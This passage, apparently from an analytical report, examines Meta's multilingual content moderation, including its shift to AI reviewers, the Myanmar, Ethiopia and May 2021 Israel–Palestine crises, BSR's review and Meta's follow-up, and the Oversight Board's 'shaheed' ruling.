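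These figures are hard to compare because the first is a share of people and the second is a number of languages. The previous 80 languages may already have included most people online. Someone who speaks both Quechua and Spanish might also count as covered because of their Spanish. Even the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, misread the claim. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues describe it as 98 percent of the languages that people online speak, which would be a much greater achievement.

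Covering a language also doesn't mean moderating it accurately. According to Nicholas and Bhatia, Meta was already claiming in 2021 that one of its multilingual models could detect harmful content in more than 100 languages.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) gives early test results for the company's new AI systems. The systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They also found more than twice as much forbidden sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. The gains are useful, but none of the results covers hate speech or incitement, where local language matters most, and Meta doesn't break any of them down by language.

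The Financial Times reported on June 25 that LLMs had already replaced about half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). For some types of content, Meta planned to raise the share above 90 percent by the end of the year. Insiders told the newspaper that the billions of dollars saved would help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta disputed this and said the reason was quality.

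Meta's models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions, as The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* also reports. The models may therefore repeat reviewers' wrong guesses about unfamiliar dialects, with no person involved who might admit to being unsure.

In November, Meta employees told The Guardian that the new systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes one who called the situation "really a mess". Some moderation teams had shrunk to half their former size, and employees said users had a harder time getting mistakes corrected.

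The employees see errors that outsiders can't, but they may also fear for their jobs, and they gave no error rates. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) also cites Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The rise could come from the new software, or from more people learning where to report a takedown.

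Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10 percent more violations. It also said users can appeal. Both the employees and Meta could be right.

### How an average can hide a failing language

In another invented example, a company makes a million moderation decisions, 900,000 in large languages and 100,000 in small ones, and human reviewers get 5 percent wrong in both groups. It then switches to an AI system that makes 20 percent fewer errors in the large languages and 50 percent more in the small ones.

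| Invented figures | Errors by people | Errors by AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large languages (90% of posts) | 45,000 | 36,000 | −20% |
| Small languages (10% of posts) | 5,000 | 7,500 | +50% |
| All languages | 50,000 | 43,500 | −13% |

The company could truthfully announce 13 percent fewer errors. The smaller a language's share of posts, the less its errors affect the overall figure. If a language supplied only 1 percent of the posts and its errors doubled, a drop of about 14 percent in every other language would still reduce total errors by 13 percent.

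There is no evidence that Meta's results look like this. The gains may be even across languages, or largest in small languages, where human review was often poor. Meta says it will switch to the new systems only where they have consistently beaten the existing ones in all its tests. That would rule out the invented case if Meta tests each language separately, but it hasn't said whether it does.

Even a separate test can be hard to interpret in a language that had no automated moderation before. Almost any system will find more violations than no system, but it will also wrongly remove some content, an automated mistake that wasn't possible before. Quechua speakers who relied on the lack of moderation to speak freely might notice these removals before the protection.

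The human score in Meta's comparison also depends on which humans took part. Meta says it compares the AI with its most experienced reviewers, but if those reviewers don't know a dialect, the AI could beat them and still be wrong most of the time. A better standard would be the judgment of native speakers from the place the posts come from.

Aswad and colleagues welcome the possible gains for low-resource languages and urge Meta to publish how its models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. Some developers already publish results by language. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), which describes another moderation model, reports results for each language so that readers can check whether the overall scores hide uneven coverage.

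Meta would have to report both how often it flags harmless posts and how often it misses hateful ones. In the tests by Sabadin and colleagues, the larger Qwen3Guard model flagged only 20 percent of the harmless Hindi posts, the lowest rate of any language, but it also missed 77 percent of the hateful ones. Judged only by the first figure, the model would seem to treat Hindi speakers most fairly.

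The tests also need to be large. Suppose a system has the same 10 percent error rate in ten languages. With 100 test posts in each, chance alone would produce a gap of about 9 percentage points, on average, between the best and worst results. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that a tester needs about 200 posts per language to reliably detect one language that is 10 points worse than the others, and about 800 to detect a difference of 5 points. Meta could afford to have native speakers label 800 posts in each of several hundred languages.

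## What happened when local moderation met a crisis?

Facebook typically needed a year to build hate speech classifiers for a country it had made a priority, but violence can spread in days. Three crises show what moderation was like in the meantime: the Myanmar army's 2017 campaign against Rohingya Muslims, the war that began in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020, and the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. All three cases concern Meta because leaked documents, UN investigators and a review done for the company provide unusually extensive evidence about its platforms.

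### Myanmar

People began warning Facebook about Myanmar in 2013, four years before the army's campaign. *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, a Reuters investigation from August 2018, names several of them. In 2014 Matt Schissler and other activists gave Facebook officials specific examples, including a Burmese page whose title promised a genocide of Muslims. Facebook removed that page. In 2015 David Madden, a technology entrepreneur who had worked in Myanmar, gave a talk at the company's headquarters about how people were using the site to stir up hatred.

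In early 2015 Facebook had two Burmese speakers reviewing posts. Reuters found that before then, most reviewers of Burmese posts spoke English. Users could post in Burmese, but the menus and the form for reporting a post were originally in English, which most people in Myanmar don't speak.

Software couldn't make up for the missing reviewers. A company official told Reuters that Facebook's systems had difficulty with Burmese script because of how fonts displayed it, a result of the Zawgyi encoding. A simple word filter that Facebook tried in May 2017 mistakenly deleted posts about chairs.

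Meanwhile, much worse posts stayed up. The Intercept's *Facebook Brushed Off the UN Five Separate Times Over Calls for Murder* (2018) describes how Facebook dismissed repeated reports about calls to kill a human rights worker. Most of the examples of hate speech that Reuters collected were still online in early August 2018, the year after the army's campaign.

Facebook then admitted that it had been "too slow to prevent misinformation and hate speech" in Myanmar, according to NDTV's *Facebook Says It Was Too Slow to Fight Hate Speech in Myanmar*. The company said it had more than 60 Burmese-language experts by June 2018, or about one for every 300,000 of its 18 million users in the country. Most of the experts had arrived after the violence.

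Later that month a UN fact-finding mission reported that the army had committed crimes against humanity and war crimes. Euronews (2018) quotes the mission's description of Facebook as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where most users thought of Facebook as the internet. The mission called the company's response "slow and ineffective", although it had improved in recent months.

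The mission was more cautious about whether the posts had caused violence. In March, its chair, Marzuki Darusman, had said that social media played a "determining role" in the conflict, Time reported. But in its August report, the mission said that the extent to which Facebook posts had led to violence "must be independently and thoroughly examined" (reprinted by CyberScoop). It also regretted that Facebook could not provide data for Myanmar alone.

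Another UN body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, reviewed 43 Facebook pages and 10,000 posts from the second half of 2017. It concluded in 2024 that coordinated campaigns on Facebook were part of a wider strategy to dehumanize the Rohingya before and during the army's crackdown. This is good evidence that the hatred was organized. But soldiers were also acting on orders, and we can't tell from the posts alone how much of the violence would have happened without Facebook.

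### A test of Facebook in Myanmar in 2026

Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) tested whether Facebook's moderation had improved. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the group found 232 public Facebook posts that it judged serious enough for international law to permit or require restricting them. More than half targeted the Rohingya. The group watched each post for a month without intervening, then used ordinary user accounts inside Myanmar to report those still online. It appealed whenever Facebook rejected a report.

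| Stage | Posts that disappeared | Posts still public |
|---|---|---|
| One month with no action by the group | 132 | 100 |
| After the group's reports | 3 | 97 |
| After the group's appeals | 13 | 84 |

Within a month, 57 percent of the posts disappeared without the group's help, and 36 percent were still public at the end. Facebook accepted 3 of the 100 reports, rejected 89 and never answered the other 8. On appeal, it reversed itself on 13 posts, about one in seven of those appealed, and agreed that they broke its rules. A user who gave up after the first rejection would have left those posts online.

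Because the group found posts through keyword searches, Facebook's recommendations and referrals from other organizations, the sample doesn't represent all hate speech in Myanmar. The group could not have found posts that Facebook deleted within minutes, so the 57 percent may understate how much Facebook removes. But Facebook shows the same notice whether a user or a moderator deletes a post, so some of the 132 may have been deleted by the people who posted them.

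The group also reported the most dangerous posts immediately and left them out of the count, because watching them for a month could have put people at risk. Only two or three posts in the sample called for imminent violence. All of them stayed up, but they are too few to show how Facebook treats such posts in general.

The reports had poor results partly because of the study's design. Posts had been up for a month before the group reported them, so classifiers and other users' complaints had already led to the removal of the easy cases. Facebook may also have already reviewed some of the remaining posts and decided that they broke no rule. The group applied international law rather than Facebook's Community Standards. It argues that anything serious enough to meet the legal standard would normally break Facebook's rules too, which is plausible but hard to confirm for each post.

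Facebook rejected most of Human Rights Myanmar's reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after the group sent them, and most of its appeals after exactly 156 hours. Decisions to remove posts came at irregular times. The group suspects that Facebook automatically closed reports that reached a deadline before anyone had assessed them. But processing decisions in batches could produce the same pattern, and the group says it can't tell which explanation is right.

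Facebook's policy had also changed since 2018. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would enforce its rules less proactively and focus its software on illegal and severe violations. Worldwide removals for hateful conduct on Facebook fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025. Meta still doesn't publish enforcement figures by country, so it is unknown how much of that drop happened in Myanmar.

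Facebook's moderation in Myanmar is probably better than it was in 2018, when most of the posts Reuters collected were still online. But the two samples are too different to measure how much it has improved.

### Ethiopia

Facebook had warnings about Ethiopia too. Nearly a year before the war, David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, asked social media companies to set up regular contact with Ethiopian civil society and channels for urgent reports, as Gathimba (2026) recalls in an opinion piece, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*. In 2020 the assassination of Hachalu Hundessa, a singer who campaigned for the Oromo ethnic group, set off riots in which at least 150 people died. Facebook translated its Community Standards into Amharic and Oromo only after the riots, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

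In *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia*, a post from late 2021, Meta executives Ndegwa and Smith write that the company had already moved Ethiopia into its highest-risk category in 2019. Meta could therefore place a country in that category while most people there could not read Facebook's rules in their own language.

The war began before Facebook had hate speech classifiers for Amharic or Oromo. By late 2021, Facebook had classifiers for both, and people who could review posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. Tigrinya is the main language of Tigray, where the war started, but Meta did not list it among the languages in which its software could find hate speech.

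Vice's *How Facebook Is Stoking a Civil War in Ethiopia* reports that Meta would not say how many moderators worked in these languages. In *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’* (Goldberg, 2026), Martha Dark of Foxglove, a British group helping to sue Meta, puts the number at about 25, covering three languages. Foxglove has an interest in a low figure, but Meta has not given a figure of its own.

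Meta said that between May and October 2021 it acted on more than 92,000 pieces of content in Ethiopia for hate speech, and that it detected about 98 percent of them before any user reported them. The second figure is a share of the posts Meta acted on. It leaves out hateful posts that nobody found, so it doesn't measure how much of the hate speech Meta caught. A company that found a hundred hateful posts out of a million could report the same 98 percent.

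A 2021 internal document cited by Vice estimated that Facebook might act on as little as 3 to 5 percent of the hate on its platform. The estimate was not specific to Ethiopia, but if it held there, the 92,000 pieces would have come from a total of roughly two to three million.

Volunteers tried to make up for what Facebook missed by sending the company spreadsheets of dangerous posts, and they often had to explain to its staff why the posts were dangerous. Berhan Taye, one of the researchers involved, said that when they used Facebook's reporting tool, they were often told that plainly hateful posts broke no rule. For some posts, only writing directly to the company's human rights staff worked. On October 30, 2021, researchers saw a viral post in Amharic that appeared to incite genocide. It stayed up for about 24 hours, and other accounts began copying it before Facebook took it down.

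### The killing of Meareg Amare

In October 2021, Facebook users accused Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, of supporting Tigrayan fighters, and published his photo and home address. A second post the next day urged readers to "drink his blood", according to Goldberg. His son, Abrham Meareg, says he repeatedly reported the posts to Facebook. On November 3, three weeks after the first post, men followed the professor home and shot him dead.

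Abrham says Facebook answered eight days later that the posts violated its rules. If so, the rules were adequate, but a reviewer applied them about a month too late.

Abrham, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal group, sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022. Facebook posts had falsely called Tekle, an Amnesty International adviser, a Tigrayan agent. The plaintiffs allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified hateful posts during the war. They want the court to make Meta demote incitement, employ enough moderators in the relevant languages, apologize and set up a fund for victims, according to Foxglove's *The case Meta has fought tooth and nail to stop*.

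Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over an American company for harm outside Kenya, and that its terms of service sent such disputes to US courts. The High Court disagreed on April 3, 2025, in a ruling summarized in Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025). The judge found that the case concerned constitutional rights, left the disputed facts for trial, and asked for a bench of at least three judges. The bench will have to consider, among other issues, whether a platform's algorithms discriminate between regions of the world.

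Meta appealed, and the Court of Appeal had not ruled by mid-October 2026. The High Court scheduled another hearing for November 12, 2026, on whether the claimants could add new evidence. The April 2025 ruling decided only that the High Court could hear the case, so four years after the claim began, no court had decided whether Facebook contributed to the professor's death.

The link between posts and violence is more specific here than in Myanmar. The posts identified one man and where he lived, and his son says the killers quoted Facebook to justify what they did. A trial would have to test that account and establish whether Facebook's algorithms spread the posts or people would have shared them anyway. Meta owns the data that could answer that question.

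Another case from the war shows why timing alone is weak evidence that a post caused violence. In September 2021 a local news outlet claimed on Facebook, without proof, that members of the Qimant minority had carried out a shooting. The same day, a militia and a mob looted and burned a Qimant village. The post may have prompted the attack, or the attackers may have been reacting to news of the shooting that they heard elsewhere.

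### Israel and Palestine, May 2021

Meta noticed the danger earlier in this case. Protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem began in mid-April 2021, and on April 23 Meta put Jerusalem under stricter rules. Israeli police entered the Al-Aqsa Mosque during prayers on May 7. On May 10 the violence escalated to rocket fire and airstrikes, which continued until Israel and Hamas agreed to a ceasefire on May 20.

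Much of what outsiders know about Meta's response comes from a review by the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR). BSR did the review for Meta after the Oversight Board recommended an independent one, and published its findings in September 2022. Its staff interviewed people inside and outside Meta, examined individual cases and saw internal data, which they considered too unreliable to publish in detail.

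BSR's review found that Meta wrongly removed some content and left up some forbidden content in both Arabic and Hebrew. Meta wrongly removed more in Arabic, relative to the number of speakers in Israel and Palestine. It left up more forbidden content in Hebrew, though BSR is less certain of this because Meta had no measure of how much it missed.

Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Without a Hebrew classifier, Meta avoided many mistaken removals of Hebrew posts but also left incitement in Hebrew online. It had lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the violence, so it had fewer people to find that incitement manually.

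The Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect. BSR's reasons are that the dialect is less common than others and that the classifier had learned from reviewers who may not have understood it. Meta may also have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who spoke other dialects. Hebrew reviewers were more likely to know the context, because Hebrew is more standardized and most of its speakers live in Israel.

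Meta's list of dangerous organizations, which it built partly from US government lists, also affected Palestinians more. Meta barred users from praising any group on the list, including Hamas, which governed Gaza. The policy had no exception for praising a listed group's work as a government, so a Gazan who praised a Hamas-run local authority for fixing a water main could have broken the rule. Violations also carried especially steep penalties.

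BSR found no sign that anyone at Meta meant to treat Palestinians worse. It described the result as unintentional bias, in which rules that look neutral affect some people more than others. An important weakness of the comparison is that nobody knew what share of Arabic and Hebrew posts broke the rules. If more Arabic posts were borderline, a system that handled both languages equally well would still have made more mistakes in Arabic.

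Cases rose to as much as ten times the usual number on peak days, and staff said there were too few reviewers in either language. But one of the worst errors had little to do with volume. An employee of a Meta contractor was copying names from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. The employee added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags while people were using Instagram and other services to post about the Al Aqsa mosque.

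The block hid #AlAqsa from search results while people were using it to discuss the police raid on one of Islam's holiest sites. Anyone who followed the news from Jerusalem would have known that the word usually referred to that site, but a contractor's employee had been able to make the change without Meta's approval. Users reported the problem on May 11, and Meta published an explanation the next day.

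Some mistaken removals still counted against users after the fighting ended. When Meta removes a post, it may add a strike to the user's account, and enough strikes can make the account harder to find in search or push its posts lower in people's feeds. A successful appeal cancels the strike, but when users did not appeal a mistaken removal, the strike stayed. Meta told users when it made their accounts harder to find in search, but not when it pushed their posts lower in feeds.

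This system depends on people having time to appeal. A journalist in Gaza during an airstrike probably had more urgent things to do. Strikes against the journalist's account could then have reduced the audience for later reporting, including posts that broke no rule.

Harm from wrongful removals is easier to attribute to Meta, because Meta removed the content. BSR concluded that the company's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression and their ability to share what was happening to them. BSR also heard reports that right-wing Israelis had used WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, to coordinate attacks on Arab and Jewish Israelis, but it did not estimate how many attacks would have failed without WhatsApp.

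### The emergency measures

In both Ethiopia and the May 2021 crisis, Meta relied on temporary measures it could start quickly. One was to declare a place a "temporary high-risk location", which tightened the rules on content about that place, mainly by restricting calls to bring weapons there. Meta also more strictly enforced its rule on veiled threats, which are threats that don't specify the violence. In Ethiopia, examples included general calls for revenge and statements that a group would "pay the price".

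Such phrases can precede a massacre, which is a good reason to remove them during a war. But a woman whose brother was murdered might write that his killers "will pay the price" and mean that she wants a trial. The stricter rule makes Meta more likely to delete her post, particularly if the reviewer is in a hurry.

Meta's rule against calls to take up arms raised a different problem in Ethiopia. On November 2, 2021, Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed called on citizens to take up arms as Tigrayan forces advanced toward the capital. Read literally, the rule forbade his supporters from repeating the appeal. Meta could either overrule a government in the middle of a war or favor one side by not enforcing the rule.

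Meta also temporarily banned claims that someone was a spy, traitor or informant. The accusations against Meareg Amare were similar, but Ndegwa and Smith don't say when the ban began, so it may have come too late to apply to them. The ban also meant that people couldn't name an actual informant on Facebook, even to warn others.

A second measure reduced the reach of reshared posts. In Ethiopia, it applied once a post had passed through a chain of two or more people. If Almaz shared a stranger's post and her cousin then reshared it from her, Facebook would show the cousin's version to fewer people. In May 2021, Meta also reduced the visibility of all repeatedly reshared content in Israel and Palestine, a measure it called "break-the-glass".

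This doesn't require software or people to understand the post, so it works equally well in Tigrinya and English. For the same reason, it can't distinguish a call for murder from a warning about an airstrike or a request for news of a missing child. This was a serious drawback in Ethiopia, where, according to experts who briefed the Oversight Board, the country's media barely covered the areas at war and people turned to Facebook instead.

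It also does little about accounts that are already popular. Vice describes a pro-government account with more than 200,000 followers that posted a photo of the journalist Lucy Kassa and called for her arrest. An account of that size can reach many people before anyone reshares its posts.

In May 2021 the limit on resharing also made it harder for users to know why their posts were reaching fewer readers. Many people reported this drop to BSR. The cause could have been the limit, strikes on their accounts, or one of two technical faults that affected Instagram stories worldwide on May 5 and 6. Users who suspected political censorship had no way to rule it out.

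The third measure was an operations center, a team of specialists from across the company who handled urgent problems together. Meta set up one for Ethiopia and another for the May 2021 crisis. These centers could speed up decisions, but they could not supply Tigrinya reviewers or a Hebrew classifier.

Meta took a few steps in Ethiopia that restricted no one's speech. It let users lock their profiles so that strangers could not enlarge or download their photos, and it hid their friend lists. These measures seem to have had the fewest drawbacks, although they would not have protected someone whose address was already circulating.

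Meta turned the measures on and off at different times. It declared Jerusalem high-risk on April 23, more than two weeks before the worst of the violence, but didn't extend the status to all of Israel, the West Bank and Gaza until May 13. The crisis team worked from May 12 until May 27, a week after the ceasefire. BSR's timeline has no end date for the high-risk status, and Ndegwa and Smith give none for any of the measures in Ethiopia.

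Meta's stricter temporary rules can forbid a sentence that its ordinary rules allow, so if Meta doesn't announce when the temporary rules end, users have to guess what they may say. Deciding to end them is also difficult because a ceasefire may not last. Ethiopia's truce of November 2022 had collapsed by November 2026, according to Gathimba.

### Why both kinds of error grew together

In a crisis, a company can easily remove more posts that it should keep and also keep more that it should remove. Suppose reviewers can check 10,000 flagged posts a day, and software normally flags 9,000. Then violence breaks out and the number of flagged posts rises tenfold to 90,000, of which 30 percent break the rules. Reviewers can still check only 10,000, which leaves 80,000 unread.

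| What the company does with the 80,000 (invented figures) | Harmless posts deleted | Forbidden posts left up |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes them all | 56,000 | 0 |
| Leaves them all up | 0 | 24,000 |
| Deletes half at random | 28,000 | 12,000 |

On a normal day the reviewers would have read every flagged post, and both columns would have been close to zero. A good classifier improves on the last row, because the company can delete the posts with the highest scores and leave up the rest. If the classifier ranks posts badly, as it probably did in Palestinian Arabic, the result is closer to deleting at random. The table also leaves out forbidden posts that the software never flagged, which would be most of them in a language without a classifier.

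The evidence for this pattern is strongest for May 2021, because BSR found both errors in both languages. In Myanmar, Facebook deleted posts about chairs in the same year that it left up calls for violence, but a bad filter explains those deletions better than a flood of posts does. Nearly all the evidence from Ethiopia is about posts that stayed up. The temporary rules probably caused some wrongful removals, but Meta published no estimate of them.

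The shortage of reviewers and tools took much longer to fix than the crises took to unfold.

| Crisis | Early warning | Violence | When the missing capacity arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 2013 | 2017 | More than 60 Burmese-language experts by June 2018 |
| Ethiopia | About a year before the war | From November 2020 | Amharic and Oromo classifiers by October 2021 |
| Israel and Palestine | April 2021 | May 2021 | Still no working Hebrew classifier when BSR reported in 2022 |

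In Myanmar and Ethiopia, the warnings came early enough for Facebook to hire people and collect training data, so the speed of events is only a partial excuse. In Israel and Palestine, Meta had less than a month's warning from the protests, but the conflict was decades old, and Meta could have built a Hebrew classifier in any of the quieter years before.

BSR recommended that Meta work out how many Arabic and Hebrew reviewers it should keep on standby. To fully cover a tenfold rise in workload, Meta would have to pay nine extra people for every one needed in an ordinary week, which no company is likely to do. A smaller reserve could at least review the posts most likely to get someone killed.

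In Ethiopia, Facebook employees also wanted to use software that looked for patterns similar to those around previously forbidden content. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the software as experimental. It needed less understanding of the language and, like the limit on resharing, was attractive mainly because Facebook could use it where it had too few people who could read the posts.

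## Who checked the platforms, and what changed as a result?

In September 2021, four months after the fighting between Israel and Hamas, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta hire a neutral outsider to find out whether the company had moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta, which says it was already planning a review, hired BSR. BSR's staff saw internal data that no journalist or activist could have obtained. But they relied on Meta to supply it, and they warn readers in a disclaimer not to treat the findings as an audit. Their 21 recommendations were not binding on Meta.

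Other people have checked platforms with different access and different powers.

| Check | What the checkers can see | What they can force a company to do |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned review, such as BSR's | Internal data and staff, as far as the company allows | Nothing |
| Oversight Board | Disputed posts, Meta's answers to questions, public comments | Restore or remove a post, and answer recommendations within 60 days |
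| Yearly audit under the EU's Digital Services Act | Any relevant data and premises | Respond in writing to criticism, with possible fines from regulators |
| Civil society escalation channels | Public posts and what local people report | Nothing |
| Leaks | Whatever the source copied | Nothing |
| Courts | Evidence that the parties file or the judge orders | Pay compensation or change its conduct |

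Leaks have produced some of the most candid information, including how Facebook ranked countries and the classifiers it lacked. But Frances Haugen's documents stop in 2021, and no one is required to update them. Courts have the most formal power, but in Kenya, arguments about jurisdiction have helped keep the cases against Meta from trial for years.

Meta's main escalation channel is its Trusted Partners program, through which nonprofits, humanitarian agencies and researchers from 113 countries report dangerous posts directly to its staff. After a case about gang violence in Haiti, the Oversight Board urged Meta to respond to these partners faster. The board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) says that Meta resolved 81 percent of cases within five days in the second quarter of 2024, up from 69 percent two years earlier, while receiving four times as much content.

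If the number of cases also quadrupled, the number that took longer than five days rose to about two and a half times what it was before. Five days is also a long time to wait during a massacre. Meta doesn't break the figures down by country or language, and it decides which partners may join. In 2023 it said that adding partners depended on having enough staff to handle their reports.

### What happened to BSR's 21 recommendations

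In its first response, Meta (2022) promised to carry out ten of the recommendations and parts of four others. It would study six more. It rejected one, a proposal to fund public research on how counterterrorism law applies to social media. Updates from Meta (2023), Meta (2024) and Meta (2025) then gave these totals:

| Position at the end of June | Done | In progress | No further action |
|---|---|---|---|
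| 2023 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 2025 | 16 | 1 | 4 |

Meta completed only two recommendations in the last year, though it appears to have completed six. The other four were things Meta said it already did before the review. It had previously counted them under "no further action" and now counts them as completed. A footnote in the final update, from December 2025, explains the change.

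At least two of those four look like real changes. They require Meta's own experts to approve new words on its blocklists, and in 2022 Meta wrote that it had "now implemented" them. Meta probably made these changes because of the mistaken #AlAqsa block in May 2021. It says it knows of no similar error since.

The other two are harder to credit. One was a system for measuring over-enforcement and under-enforcement during a crisis. The company replied that its operations centers already monitored both, but BSR had found that Meta had no specific metric for under-enforcement.

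Meta also calls all 16 "fully implemented", although it had promised to carry out only parts of three of them. For example, BSR asked it to work out how many Hebrew and Arabic reviewers it should keep on standby. Meta closed that item in 2024 without publishing a number. It said that its approach was unchanged and that it had added Hebrew moderation resources after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023.

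One of the most useful changes came in November 2024, three and a half years after the crisis, when Meta began sending Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand their dialect. Meta had spent part of that time reviewing two years of data, and said the change required rebuilding its systems. It expects fewer errors as a result, but has published no error rate from before or after the change.

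In September 2022, the month BSR's review came out, Meta announced a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech. Two years later, twelve civil society groups wrote in a letter, ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), that inflammatory Hebrew posts were still "running rampant". They asked Meta to publish the classifier's precision and recall, but Meta's final update doesn't include either figure.

Of the five recommendations that Meta dropped or left unfinished, four would have required it to explain or measure more:

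- Meta refused to publish its internal guidance for moderators.
- It stopped work on telling users more precisely why they had received a strike, citing higher priorities.
- It gave up on tracking hate speech by target. Meta recorded only how severe a post was, so BSR couldn't tell whether antisemitic posts had increased in May 2021.
- It has not finished counting government requests that cite its own rules instead of a law.

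In 2021 Meta promised to report five figures for each country, including how many posts it removed under its own rules after government requests. That figure would show how many posts disappear worldwide after an official complains, as 92 Saudi accounts, pages and profiles did in August 2026. By 2025 Meta was still building the system to record these figures. It says confidentiality duties and gaps in its internal logs have slowed the work.

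A 2022 joint statement published by Human Rights Watch says that Israel's Cyber Unit sends Meta tens of thousands of voluntary requests a year and that Meta has historically complied with about 90 percent of them. Meta publishes no totals that could be used to check these figures.

The signatories of the same statement dispute BSR's finding that the bias was unintentional. They argue that they had warned Meta for years, so the bias became intentional when Meta failed to act. That stretches the meaning of "intentional", since ignoring a problem is different from wanting it. But a company that has read a review like BSR's can no longer say it didn't know about the gap. Meta decided to stop trying to track hate by target, so people can hold it responsible for what it fails to notice as a result.

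### The missing baseline

BSR could find individual mistakes, but it could not determine how many posts Meta should have removed. Meta had estimates of how much content broke its rules across the Arabic market, which combines Palestinian posts with Egyptian and Moroccan ones, but it had no separate estimates for Israel or Palestine. Without those, the same removal count could mean that Meta removed too many posts or too few.

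Suppose that Meta removes 500 of every 100,000 Arabic posts and 200 of every 100,000 Hebrew posts.

| Posts that really break the rules, per 100,000 (invented figures) | What the removals would then mean |
|---|---|
| 200 Arabic, 200 Hebrew | Meta wrongly removed at least 300 Arabic posts |
| 500 Arabic, 500 Hebrew | Meta wrongly left up at least 300 Hebrew posts |
| 800 Arabic, 200 Hebrew | Meta wrongly left up at least 300 Arabic posts |

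Over-enforcement is easier to measure than under-enforcement, because a reviewer can recheck a sample of removed posts. To measure under-enforcement, someone has to look for violations among all the posts that stayed up.

The remedy is to have native speakers label a random sample of everything people posted in a country, including posts the company later removed. Only the company can do this properly, because outsiders such as Human Rights Myanmar can't sample posts it has already deleted.

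The sample has to be large. At the 0.29 percent rate of hate speech that Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter, 10,000 posts would include only about 29 hateful ones. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4 percent. Halving that range would take about 40,000 posts, which is a lot of work for a nonprofit but not for Meta.

Even a perfect baseline wouldn't determine the right rate of enforcement. Someone still has to decide how many harmless posts a company may delete to catch one call for murder, and the answer may change during a war.

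The lack of published error rates also makes it hard to judge Meta when it loosens its rules. When Mark Zuckerberg announced such a change in January 2025, he said earlier efforts had led to too many mistakes and too much censorship. Meta gave no examples or error rates to support this, according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

### How the rule on "shaheed" changed

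The Arabic word *shaheed* is usually translated as "martyr", but people also use it for someone who died in an accident or a natural disaster, and some parents use it as a child's name. Meta treated the word as praise whenever it referred to someone on its list of dangerous individuals, and removed such posts even when they were news reports. Meta told the Oversight Board that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

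Meta's staff had begun to reconsider the rule in 2020 but could not agree on a new one. In February 2023 the company asked the Board whether to keep the ban, allow the word only in contexts such as news reports and neutral discussion, or allow it in any post that contained no other praise and no sign of violence.

The Board had nearly finished its answer when Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. It delayed publication to check whether its advice would hold up in such a crisis, decided that it would, and published in March 2024. It recommended a version of the third option. Meta should remove a post for calling a listed person *shaheed* only if the post broke another rule or contained one of three signals:

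- a picture of a weapon
- a stated intention to carry or use one, or a call to do so
- a reference to an event that Meta had designated as violent, such as a terrorist attack.

Meta had proposed six signals, including military language. The Board's version had three, and a news report could stay up even if it contained one of them.

The argument against the ban was that the word has many meanings and that Meta had admitted it might be removing a lot of harmless speech. The Board's summary does not include a count of wrongful removals.

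Meta then tested the advice on real posts from countries where the word was common. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) says that the three signals caught the most harmful content without restricting too much speech. In July 2024 Meta accepted the new rule in full.

Afterward, the Board's data team counted posts containing the word that had received more than 50,000 views. The daily number was 19.5 percent higher between October 2024 and April 2025 than between March and August 2024. The data covered 31,498 posts, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise. But events could explain some of it. Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, in September 2024 and Yahya Sinwar, the leader of Hamas, in October, which would have given many people new reasons to write *shaheed* under any policy. Comparing *shaheed* with a related word that Meta had never restricted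 would have helped separate the effect of the policy change from the effect of these events.

The count also doesn't measure any harm the change caused. CyberWell, a group that monitors antisemitism online, warned in *Shaheed* (2024) that the looser rule could spread material glorifying terrorism. Neither Meta nor the Board has published an estimate of how many such posts now stay up.

The Board had also asked Meta to publish data on how well its classifiers for this policy performed, in a form that allowed comparison across languages. That would have made these questions easier to answer. Meta declined, citing "a number of limitations", and marked the recommendation complete.

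Still, Meta accepted the new rule within a few months of the Board's advice, much less time than dialect routing took. The change was narrower, and Meta had asked for the advice. The Board had also said in advance that success would mean new wording in the Community Standards and in the guidance for reviewers. BSR set no such tests, which left Meta to decide when it had done enough.

### The Board's reach

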